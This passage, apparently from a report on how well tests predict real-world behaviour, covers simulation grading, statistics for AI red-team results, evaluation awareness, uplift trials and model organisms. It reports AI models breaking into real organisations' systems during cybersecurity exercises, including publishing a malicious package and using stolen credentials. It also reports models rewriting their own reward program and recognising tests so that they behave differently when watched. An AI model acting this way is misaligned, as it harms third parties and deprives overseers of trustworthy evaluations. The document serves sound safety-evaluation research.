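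The average was 2.9, which Babula and colleagues considered very good for a telescope that nobody could test in space, but the overall score was only 1.3. An average can hide a fatal weakness, because long experience and good management do not make up for a program that calculates the wrong thing. NASA's early drafts used a weighted average, but its engineering board replaced it with the minimum at the final review.

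The minimum was misleading too. The verification grade was low because the team used a commercial program and had not asked the vendor for its records of certain software tests. The same program got the top grade for its history of successful use in space missions. If the team had obtained satisfactory records, the verification grade and the overall score would both have risen to 2.0, although the model's predictions would have been the same. The telescope was launched in 2021 and has pointed more steadily than its designers required. A score of 1.3 would have been a poor reason to expect trouble, although the telescope's performance does not prove that the vibration model was accurate.

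The 2024 version avoids both problems by having no overall score. Decision-makers then have to weigh eleven grades themselves, and they may well average them informally.

Assessors may also give different grades to the same evidence. NASA limits this by defining some terms with numbers. Engineers know "few" of a model's sensitivities if they know less than 20%, and "most" if they know more than half. But assessors still have to decide whether a test environment is "representative" and whether a new use differs from earlier ones in "minor" or "moderate" ways. For the telescope, Babula and colleagues gave validation a 3 although the observatory was too large for a vibration test of the whole structure, and they called the grade "arguable". The two experts who reviewed safety arguments for Greenwell and colleagues both flagged only 8 of the 45 fallacies, so we shouldn't assume that people grading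 simulations will agree.

Combined models are even harder to grade. Babula and colleagues tried to grade two complete simulations of the telescope's pointing, found it too difficult, and graded only the structural model that both contained. A driving simulator would be harder still to grade because it combines models of sensors, tyres, weather and other drivers. High grades for each part would not show that the parts work together.

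The best argument for grading is that it makes omissions hard to overlook. An engineer who has never compared a braking simulation with a real car can still write a long and impressive report about its physics. On NASA's scale, that engineer can't give validation more than a 1, and the decision-maker sees that grade next to the threshold. The grade is useful even if assessors disagree about whether a better-tested model deserves a 2 or a 3. Grading also addresses oversimplification directly, since the fallacy consists of leaving out the evidence that the validation grade requires.

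There seems to be little evidence on whether grades lead to better decisions. Soon after the 2008 standard came out, Babula and colleagues reported that scales of this kind had not been used much, and they passed on a recommendation to collect data on how well NASA's worked. Researchers could test this by giving experienced managers the results of old simulations whose accuracy engineers have since measured. They would show the grades to only half the managers, then compare how well the two groups told the accurate simulations from the inaccurate ones. Until someone does this, regulators have better reason to use grades to find missing evidence than to decide that a simulation is accurate enough.

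## AI test environments as evidence about deployment

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff and outside testers run evaluations. They might ask the model for help with a weapon, give it a programming task, or let it read the email of an invented company to see whether it misuses what it finds. The AI model in these tests is usually the real system, the same program that customers will use, but the users, tools, data and stakes around it are artificial. An evaluation is therefore much like a hardware-in-the-loop test, and the correspondence claim is about the setting rather than the AI model.

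| | Typical test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A fixed list of prompts written by testers | Whatever users and other programs send |
| Length of task | Minutes or hours | Sometimes days, with thousands of steps |
| Tools | Imitation files, websites and accounts | Real ones, sometimes with access to money or private data |
| Surrounding software | Often no filters or monitors | The product's own instructions, filters and monitors |
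| Other agents | Usually none | Other AI agents, including copies of the same one |
| Version | The one that existed on the day of the test | One that the developer may keep changing |

Some of these differences make a test harsher than ordinary use. Testers who want to know whether an AI model can carry out a cyberattack usually switch off the filters that would block one, so a successful attack in the test may overstate the danger to customers. Other differences make the test milder. An AI model that follows its instructions throughout a twenty-minute test may not do so when it runs for twenty hours in ordinary use.

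Late changes can matter even when the developer tests the final version. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. The first was trained on tasks it could not finish legitimately, where only accepting failure was rewarded. The second was not, and employees found it more usable. It did slightly worse in the alignment tests, which look for behaviour its developers did not intend, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version and now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5 behaving worse than its successors.

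### Three conditions for trusting a clean result

In red-teaming, testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three conditions for inferring from such a test that a model will behave safely in deployment. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent deployment inputs, and the result must generalise beyond the particular test items.

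The first condition depends on the same arithmetic as track tests for a rare braking fault. Suppose an AI model gives no harmful answer to any of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p* and the prompts are independent, the probability of this clean result is

$$(1-p)^{520}.$$

The probability is 5% when *p* is 0.57%, or one in 174, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. A service that receives a million such requests a day could still give about 5,700 harmful answers a day.

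Kaur also calculates how often an AI model with a given harm rate would get a clean result by luck:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

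The largest of the eight test collections that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. That is enough to detect harms that occur once in a hundred requests, but nearly useless for detecting those that occur once in a hundred thousand. The rarer harms matter more if a single harmful answer could help someone make a biological weapon.

How much a clean result should change a tester's mind depends on the harm rates being compared. Suppose a tester thinks the harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean answers, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 answers lower the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%.

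Real test collections are somewhat weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because they often contain many prompts written from one template. If the prompts come in families of ten and the answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1.9. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 274 independent ones, too few even for the 1% row of the table.

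Besides using more prompts, testers can have a skilled team try to provoke harm from the AI model. Suppose the team would succeed against 90% of dangerous AI models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it tries and fails, a tester who thought the AI model was 50% likely to be dangerous should lower that probability to 10%. If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure should lower the probability only to 40%. These rates are invented. To measure the success rate against dangerous models, testers would have to try the team on an AI model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the rate.

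A high attack success rate (the share of attempts that provoke harm) is therefore hard to interpret on its own. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues (2026) examine when this rate validly measures a system's safety. According to Kaur, they conclude that the conditions for using it to compare two systems are rarely met.

Kaur's second condition is that test inputs represent deployment, and a larger sample does not help to meet it. Suppose an AI model gives harmful answers only to requests in Welsh, and the test is entirely in English. Even a million harmless answers would put no upper bound on the harm rate for requests in Welsh. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries.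 A measure based on meaning gave almost the same result.

Most people never ask a chatbot for anything harmful, so a set of harmful requests should look unlike ordinary use. That difference is therefore weaker evidence against the test collections than it may seem. The relevant comparison is with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

The third condition fails if the AI model has learned to pass the test without becoming safer in general. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using a test of fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models sometimes misbehaved. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a Claude model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though such training looks less relevant.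 Training on stories about AI systems behaving well, and on documents about how Claude should act, also helped.

A good test score is weaker evidence about deployment if the AI's training closely resembled the test, just as a simulation's accuracy is weaker evidence if the simulation was fitted to its own test data. Outsiders usually don't know how close the resemblance was. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that it is hard to tell whether companies' training just taught their AI models to game the published alignment benchmarks.

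### AI models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a bridge, may behave differently if something in its input indicates that it is being tested. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. The closest precedent in engineering is probably the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory tests and reduce their emissions during them, and measurements on the road revealed higher emissions. An AI model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone programming it to.

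Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it treats as real and in 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see misbehaviour in

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.59\%$$

of their tests, less than an eighth of the real rate.

A test can also overstate the danger if the AI model does something harmful because it has worked out that nothing in the test is real. Without knowing how the AI model behaves when it recognises a test, evaluators can't tell whether to adjust the result up or down.

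The main way to measure evaluation awareness is to show an AI model records of past interactions and ask which were tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 AI models and 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions per record, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical task or to measure performance. The model's score for a record was the share of its answers that pointed to a test.

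Each AI model's result is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real interaction, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The results for the 12 AI models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families did better than the older ones. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 records from 61 sources and found values of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 for tasks in which the AI model acted as an agent. The two studies used different records, so comparing their overall figures doesn't establish a trend.

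Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what an AI model would notice unprompted, because the question itself draws attention to the possibility of a test. This assumes that the AI models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also don't measure whether an AI model would act on what it recognised. Other experiments indicate that recognising a test can affect behaviour. When several research groups altered the internal signals associated with this recognition, the AI models' safety-relevant behaviour changed.

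The measurement also has problems. In one experiment, six AI models judged real coding conversations that each of the six had produced. On average, they classified Claude's conversations as tests 41% of the time, GPT's 53% and Gemini's 60%. All of these conversations were real, so part of the score reflects the style of the model that wrote the answers. These figures also show that AI models often mistake real work for a test.

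Another approach is to check whether AI models mention the test while they work. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. But a model's failure to mention the test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognized it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six AI models and found no mention of a test in more than 93.9% of samples. Yet for all six models, a simple classifier could use the internal activations to separate test prompts from real ones.

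The classifier may have partly picked up differences in topic or style, because the real prompts came from public chat logs and the others from benchmarks. Even so, the information was present inside AI models that almost never wrote about it. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its audits from runs in which the AI model did not mention a test, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness of being tested.

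### Tests built from real usage

One way to make a test realistic is to base it on something that really happened. Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI (2025) proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having a new AI model write a replacement. The user's messages are then genuine and the mix of topics matches real use, which also helps with Kaur's second condition.

Such a test still differs from deployment because the earlier answers come from a different AI model and no user will respond to the new answer. Li and colleagues checked whether the original model affects how much a conversation looks like a test. They had six AI models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations and then judge whether the results looked like tests. However many messages were replaced, the identity of the original model explained between 8% and 11% of the variation in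 scores, whereas it would explain none in perfectly neutral data.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend using conversations from the same family of AI models. That is practical for a company that already has millions of users, but an outside tester or a new company may have no such data. A company can get the missing evidence by releasing a new AI model in stages, but the model then affects real people.

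Conversations from ordinary use also contain few examples of rare and serious misbehaviour, for the reasons in Kaur's table. Developers can study such misbehaviour by starting from known incidents instead, and in 2026 they had several to choose from.

### The simulation that was connected to the internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which the test environment differed from its description. An outside company had built cybersecurity exercises in which a Claude model had to find a secret piece of data on an invented network. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had made it available. In seven runs, each involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

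In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

The exercises assumed that the test environment was isolated, but it was not. Anthropic found the first three incidents later by searching about 141,000 records. The search missed a group of records that contained the fourth. Checking for an internet connection before each run would have been much easier, but people tend to trust their test equipment, as Perkin-Elmer trusted the instrument it used to shape Hubble's mirror.

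Anthropic published its first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July 2026. The company then thought that Claude had attacked real targets because Claude mistook them for part of the simulation, which would have made the incidents mostly an operational failure. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September because it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

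To test the explanation, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing, and that it was reckless about the consequences.

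Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed from the matching name that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model first concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. Stopping may have been luck, because the model continued in most reruns.

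These incidents weaken a common excuse for disregarding harmful behaviour in a test, which is that the AI model wrote that nothing there was real. The excuse is reasonable only if the model would recognise a real situation. Mythos 5 did not, or at least did not act as if it had. Anthropic suggests this may be because many training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in another one.

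Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to see how other Claude models would behave. In one, the only solution to the exercise lay outside the permitted systems. In another, the AI model could not finish an ordinary programming job without going outside its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in.

| | Severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary in the programming job |
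|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% of runs | 59% of runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer AI models did better than Mythos 5 in both tests, but it is hard to estimate rates of misbehaviour in deployment from the percentages. An automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often customers give an AI model an impossible task with unclear permissions. In every run of the cybersecurity exercise where the AI model took a severely harmful action, it had written that the situation was fake in some way. This was true of the reconstruction, whereas Mythos 5 had been wrong to think so in the original incident.

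The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately provided a real internet connection in a separate test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. That rate, 21%, is far below the 82% in Anthropic's simulation. The gap doesn't measure the simulation's error, because the two tests used different tasks and definitions of misbehaviour, but it does show that it would be unwise to quote either figure as the rate at which Mythos 5 misbehaves.

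Anthropic also gave the newer AI models the original records up to a critical point and had them take the next step. When Opus 5 continued from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it never went ahead with the attack. When Opus 5 continued from the internal research model's record, it almost always did. A developer with only the first record would have concluded that Opus 5 was safe in such situations, and one with only the second would have concluded that it was unsafe. Other models had taken the earlier actions in both records, so neither result shows how often Opus 5 would reach that point by itself.

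Anthropic's audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems, so the company had not checked its AI models under the conditions in which the incidents occurred. It has since added such exercises and is adapting its audits to cover runs with thousands of steps, as well as several agents working together. It expects that other gaps remain.

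### How institutions treat the gap

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by a group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how AI systems will perform or what risks they will pose in use. It adds that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from deployment, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

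Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable AI models, the code asks for evaluations with external validity, meaning that the results must be a good enough proxy for behaviour outside the test environment. Developers can support external validity by documenting the environment and how it differs from real use. The code also expects them to test the model with tools and surrounding software like those it will have in use, and to reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms.

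A developer that follows these rules can't commit the oversimplification fallacy by leaving out the test setting. But listing the differences between the test and deployment doesn't show how much they affect the results. If a developer truthfully reported that its test used simulated websites and short tasks, a regulator still wouldn't know whether the real rate of misbehaviour was two or a hundred times the measured rate. Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate this for AI evaluations.

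METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has raised the same difficulty about Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that the model posed little risk of sabotage. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests behind that case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

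The August report argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

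The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their text or stop its publication, though it did neither. Their distinction still matters for a safety case. If an AI model is unable to cause a catastrophe, it doesn't matter whether it behaves better in tests than in use. An argument from inability therefore depends less on how realistic the tests are, provided the AI model performed as well as it could in them. But the argument weakens with each more capable AI model, and the developer then has to rely more on the evidence that Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate.

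## Substitute tasks and substitute models in AI safety research

A realistic test setting doesn't help much if researchers measure the wrong thing or study the wrong AI model. Researchers often test models on tasks that are easy to score, because the harm or benefit they care about is rare, slow or dangerous to produce. They also study small or specially trained models in place of the ones people will use. Both substitutions need a claim that the substitute corresponds to what it replaces.

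### From a benchmark score to real harm

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a quick way to mark the answers. In early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This raised the worry that such an AI model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, but that conclusion needs several assumptions besides the score:

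| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| From score to ability | The questions measure the skill, and the AI model has not memorised the answers |
| From the questions to the whole job | The questions cover everything the job requires |
| From the AI model to its user | The user knows what to ask and notices wrong answers |
| From advice to action | The user can carry out the advice by hand |
| From single steps to a finished project | No remaining step is too hard |
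| From a finished project to harm | Someone wants to cause harm, gets the materials and evades other safeguards |

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability in question, and content validity if it covers all the important parts of that ability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of poor construct validity, in which AI help raises people's scores by making their answers more fluent or longer without improving their skill.

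A benchmark with poor content validity can leave out the hardest part of a job. Suppose a novice attempts a five-step project, with a 50% chance of success at each of four steps and a 5% chance at the remaining step. An AI model that raises the success rate on each of the four easier steps to 90% would look impressive on a benchmark that covers only those steps. The novice's chance of finishing the project would rise tenfold, from 0.3% to 3.3%, but almost every attempt would still fail.

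A low score can support a safety claim better than a high score supports a claim of danger. If an AI model can't answer the benchmark's questions even when experts prompt it, it probably can't guide a novice through the whole project. Companies used to rely on this argument, but METR points out that AI models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. If a model scores highly, its developer has to show that one of the later assumptions fails to argue that the model is safe, and the benchmark provides no evidence about those assumptions.

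*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety arguments for AI often rest on proxy measures like these, or on a comparison with an existing system that nobody certified. Both kinds of argument are weaker than one based on the outcome itself.

### Trials with novices

Two studies from February 2026 gave AI models to novices and measured what the novices achieved. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used biology problems that people can solve on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The results look very different from each other:

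| Test | AI models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting questions, AI model alone | o3 | Better than 94% of virology experts |
| Computer-based problems, novices | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone |
| Three core laboratory tasks, novices | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and others | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% with the internet alone |

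In the laboratory trial, 153 people with little or no relevant experience worked for eight weeks without human guidance. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The three core tasks together imitate part of the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group completed all three, as did five in the internet-only group. The researchers had switched off the AI models' safety classifiers, so refusals should not explain this result.

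These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it to about a quarter. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they found without AI, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time.

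The more detailed results suggest that AI helped a little. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In a cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days earlier. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end of that range is probably the study's most useful number for a safety case, but it applies only to novices using AI models from mid-2025.

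Users account for part of the gap between the benchmark and laboratory results. In Zhang's study, AI models working alone often did better than novices working with them. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In their study, four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a picture for the models to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

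Wrong advice from the AI models seems to explain another part. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. One laboratory task began with choosing the right materials, which required only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of the 56 completed the task, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded at the practical part did so. Lack of practical skill therefore seems to explain fewer of the failures than it first appeared to.

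This matters for predicting what newer AI models will do. Better advice would hardly have helped if poor manual skill had been the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial might well find a larger effect.

The trial was also a simplified model of the danger it studied. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for someone working in secret. But participants could work only during fixed hours, while a determined person might spend months learning to use AI models well or build special tools around them. METR says it is not yet known whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

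The only evidence for the last step, from laboratory skill to harm, is opinion. The forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a fivefold effect in a future trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Many of these experts had expected the 2025 trial to find a much larger effect than it did.

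### How quickly the results age

Four leading AI models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmarks. Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial needed the full attention of four people for more than a year, but it cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks.

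Earlier trials show that the answer can depend a lot on the AI model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial with 30 experts and Claude 3 that found no significant benefit. It also lists a later trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. The trials had different designs, so the AI models probably account for only some of the difference between their results.

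Two trials from November 2026 used newer AI models, but neither repeated the laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus, with help from one of two AI models, Beam or Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was an outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That seems too strong, because comparing two models cannot by itself show how much either helps. Reflection has also begun laboratory trials.

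The other trial measured research skill. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, but it suggests that a trial can become outdated after one or two model releases.

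### Software that passes its tests

Programming benchmarks have a similar problem, which is easier to study because it doesn't require handling a virus. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. An AI model changes the code to solve each problem, and it succeeds if the changed code passes automated tests. In practice, a project's maintainers also decide whether to accept a change.

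METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 changes written by AI models, without telling them who had written each one. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

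Even after this adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some were badly written, some broke another part of the program, and some did not solve the problem. METR does not conclude that the AI models could not write acceptable code, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer could revise the work after criticism. All five models are also old now.

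Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains that the tests in these benchmarks often come from the original programmer's change and may reject a different solution that works. This was rare in METR's sample, where the maintainers found a valid solution among the rejected ones for only one of 27 problems. For a claim that an AI model lacks some dangerous ability, overly strict tests are a more serious problem than lenient ones, because they make the model look less capable than it is.

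Acceptance by a maintainer is also a proxy. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 accepted bug fixes in which acceptance was a weak indicator of the code's later quality. It also cites a much larger study in which a contributor's personal connections to a project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. METR avoided that second problem by hiding who wrote the code, but finding out whether AI improves software would still require following the software for longer.

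### AI models with planted faults

Biologists learn about human genes by studying model organisms such as fruit flies, which are cheap and breed quickly. AI researchers use the same term for an AI system that they deliberately train to show a fault, such as deception or a hidden bias, so they can study how to find and remove it.

The main advantage of model organisms is that researchers already know which models are faulty. If an auditor finds no deception in an ordinary AI model, there may have been none, or the auditor may have missed it. With ten faulty models and ten normal ones, researchers can count the faults the auditor finds and the false alarms it raises. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses model organisms for this reason, and because other explanations are hard to rule out when a fault has arisen by itself.

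The main objection is that planted faults may be too easy to find. Researchers usually plant a fault by training an AI model on many examples of one narrow behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 model organisms with that of the original AI models on unrelated text. The differences revealed the subject of the training, and an automated investigator with access to them did much better than one that could only question the model. Ordinary training uses far more varied data, which should leave weaker and more scattered traces. A detection method could therefore succeed on all 33 model organisms and still miss a fault that arose in ordinary training.

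In *How to train your model organism* (2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace show that planted faults can also be too hard to find. They argue that a good model organism should show the fault reliably, keep its general abilities, and otherwise write and process text much like the original model. They check two published collections of model organisms against these criteria.

One collection consisted of small AI models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original researchers had trained them to imitate the desired answers, which damaged their general conversation and, much more severely, the naturalness of their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with the same rules, using pairs of better and worse answers instead, and this largely repaired both problems.

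They also tested nine detection tools on both versions. One of these, the "logit lens", translates an AI model's unfinished internal calculations into words. Its results improved most where retraining had best restored general ability. Across 19 model organisms in the second collection, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A researcher who used only damaged model organisms might therefore have rejected a useful tool.

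To limit such damage, Wang and colleagues recommend blending the faulty AI model with the original. If $W_0$ stands for the original's internal parameters and $W_f$ for those of the faulty version, the blend is

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_f.$$

The fault has its full strength at *q* = 1 and disappears at *q* = 0. Researchers look for a value in between that keeps the fault but removes most of the side effects. Adding ordinary conversations to the training, as the study of the 33 model organisms had recommended, sometimes made the models worse at conversation and reasoning.

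Wang and colleagues tried these methods on new model organisms with medical biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women. An automated investigator's success at finding these biases again varied with how well the models met the criteria.

The study gives good reason to check a model organism for damage before using it to judge a detection tool. It is weaker evidence about which tools would work on a large commercial AI model, because the two published collections used AI models with only one or two billion parameters and most of the results are correlations. Wang and colleagues also treat similarity to the original AI model as a sign of realism, which is reasonable for a fault that ordinary training adds late. But a fault that develops throughout training may change much more of the AI model.

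### What a planted fault can show

A model organism is enough to show that a fault is possible. If researchers train an AI model to hide its aims and it does so, models of that kind can hide their aims.

A model organism does not show that the fault arises in ordinary training, because the researchers put it there. A 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, discussed in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to showing this. The researchers trained AI models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote the program that calculated their own reward, although nobody had trained them to do that. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it. The researchers had still arranged the earlier steps, and Uuk and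 colleagues point out that it is unknown whether models would do this without that arrangement.

Success on planted faults supports a claim that a remedy works on natural faults only if both kinds respond to it in the same way. They may not if narrow training stores the planted fault in an unusually simple form. Researchers can check this only on faults that nobody planted, such as Claude Mythos 5's break-ins during cybersecurity tests. A remedy that works on model organisms and also stops that behaviour, without any training on the incident itself, would be much more convincing than one that has worked only on model organisms.

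If planted faults are easier to remove than natural ones, a remedy that fails on a model organism will probably fail on natural faults too. Given Wang and colleagues' results, researchers cannot assume that planted faults are easier to remove.

### Nineteen studies of loss of control

Uuk and colleagues examined how well such experiments support the concern that developers could lose the ability to predict or steer an AI system. They chose 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to that loss, such as strategic deception and self-replication. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all.

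Three of the researchers rated the construct, content and external validity of each assessment as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, two or more ratings of "reasonable" made the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on what the study found. All other cases counted as "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". The researchers then combined the studies of each property.

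None of the 25 assessments got a rating of "reasonable" for external validity. Typical problems were artificial crises, prompts that pushed the AI model towards a goal, and tests on only one family of AI models. Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is.

The ratings depend on judgement, and Uuk and colleagues worked out what stricter or more lenient raters might have concluded:

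| Property | Stricter | Actual | More lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency (pursuing goals independently) | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Persuasion, self-preservation, reward hacking, pursuing unintended goals | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
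| Situational awareness (knowing about itself and its situation) | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

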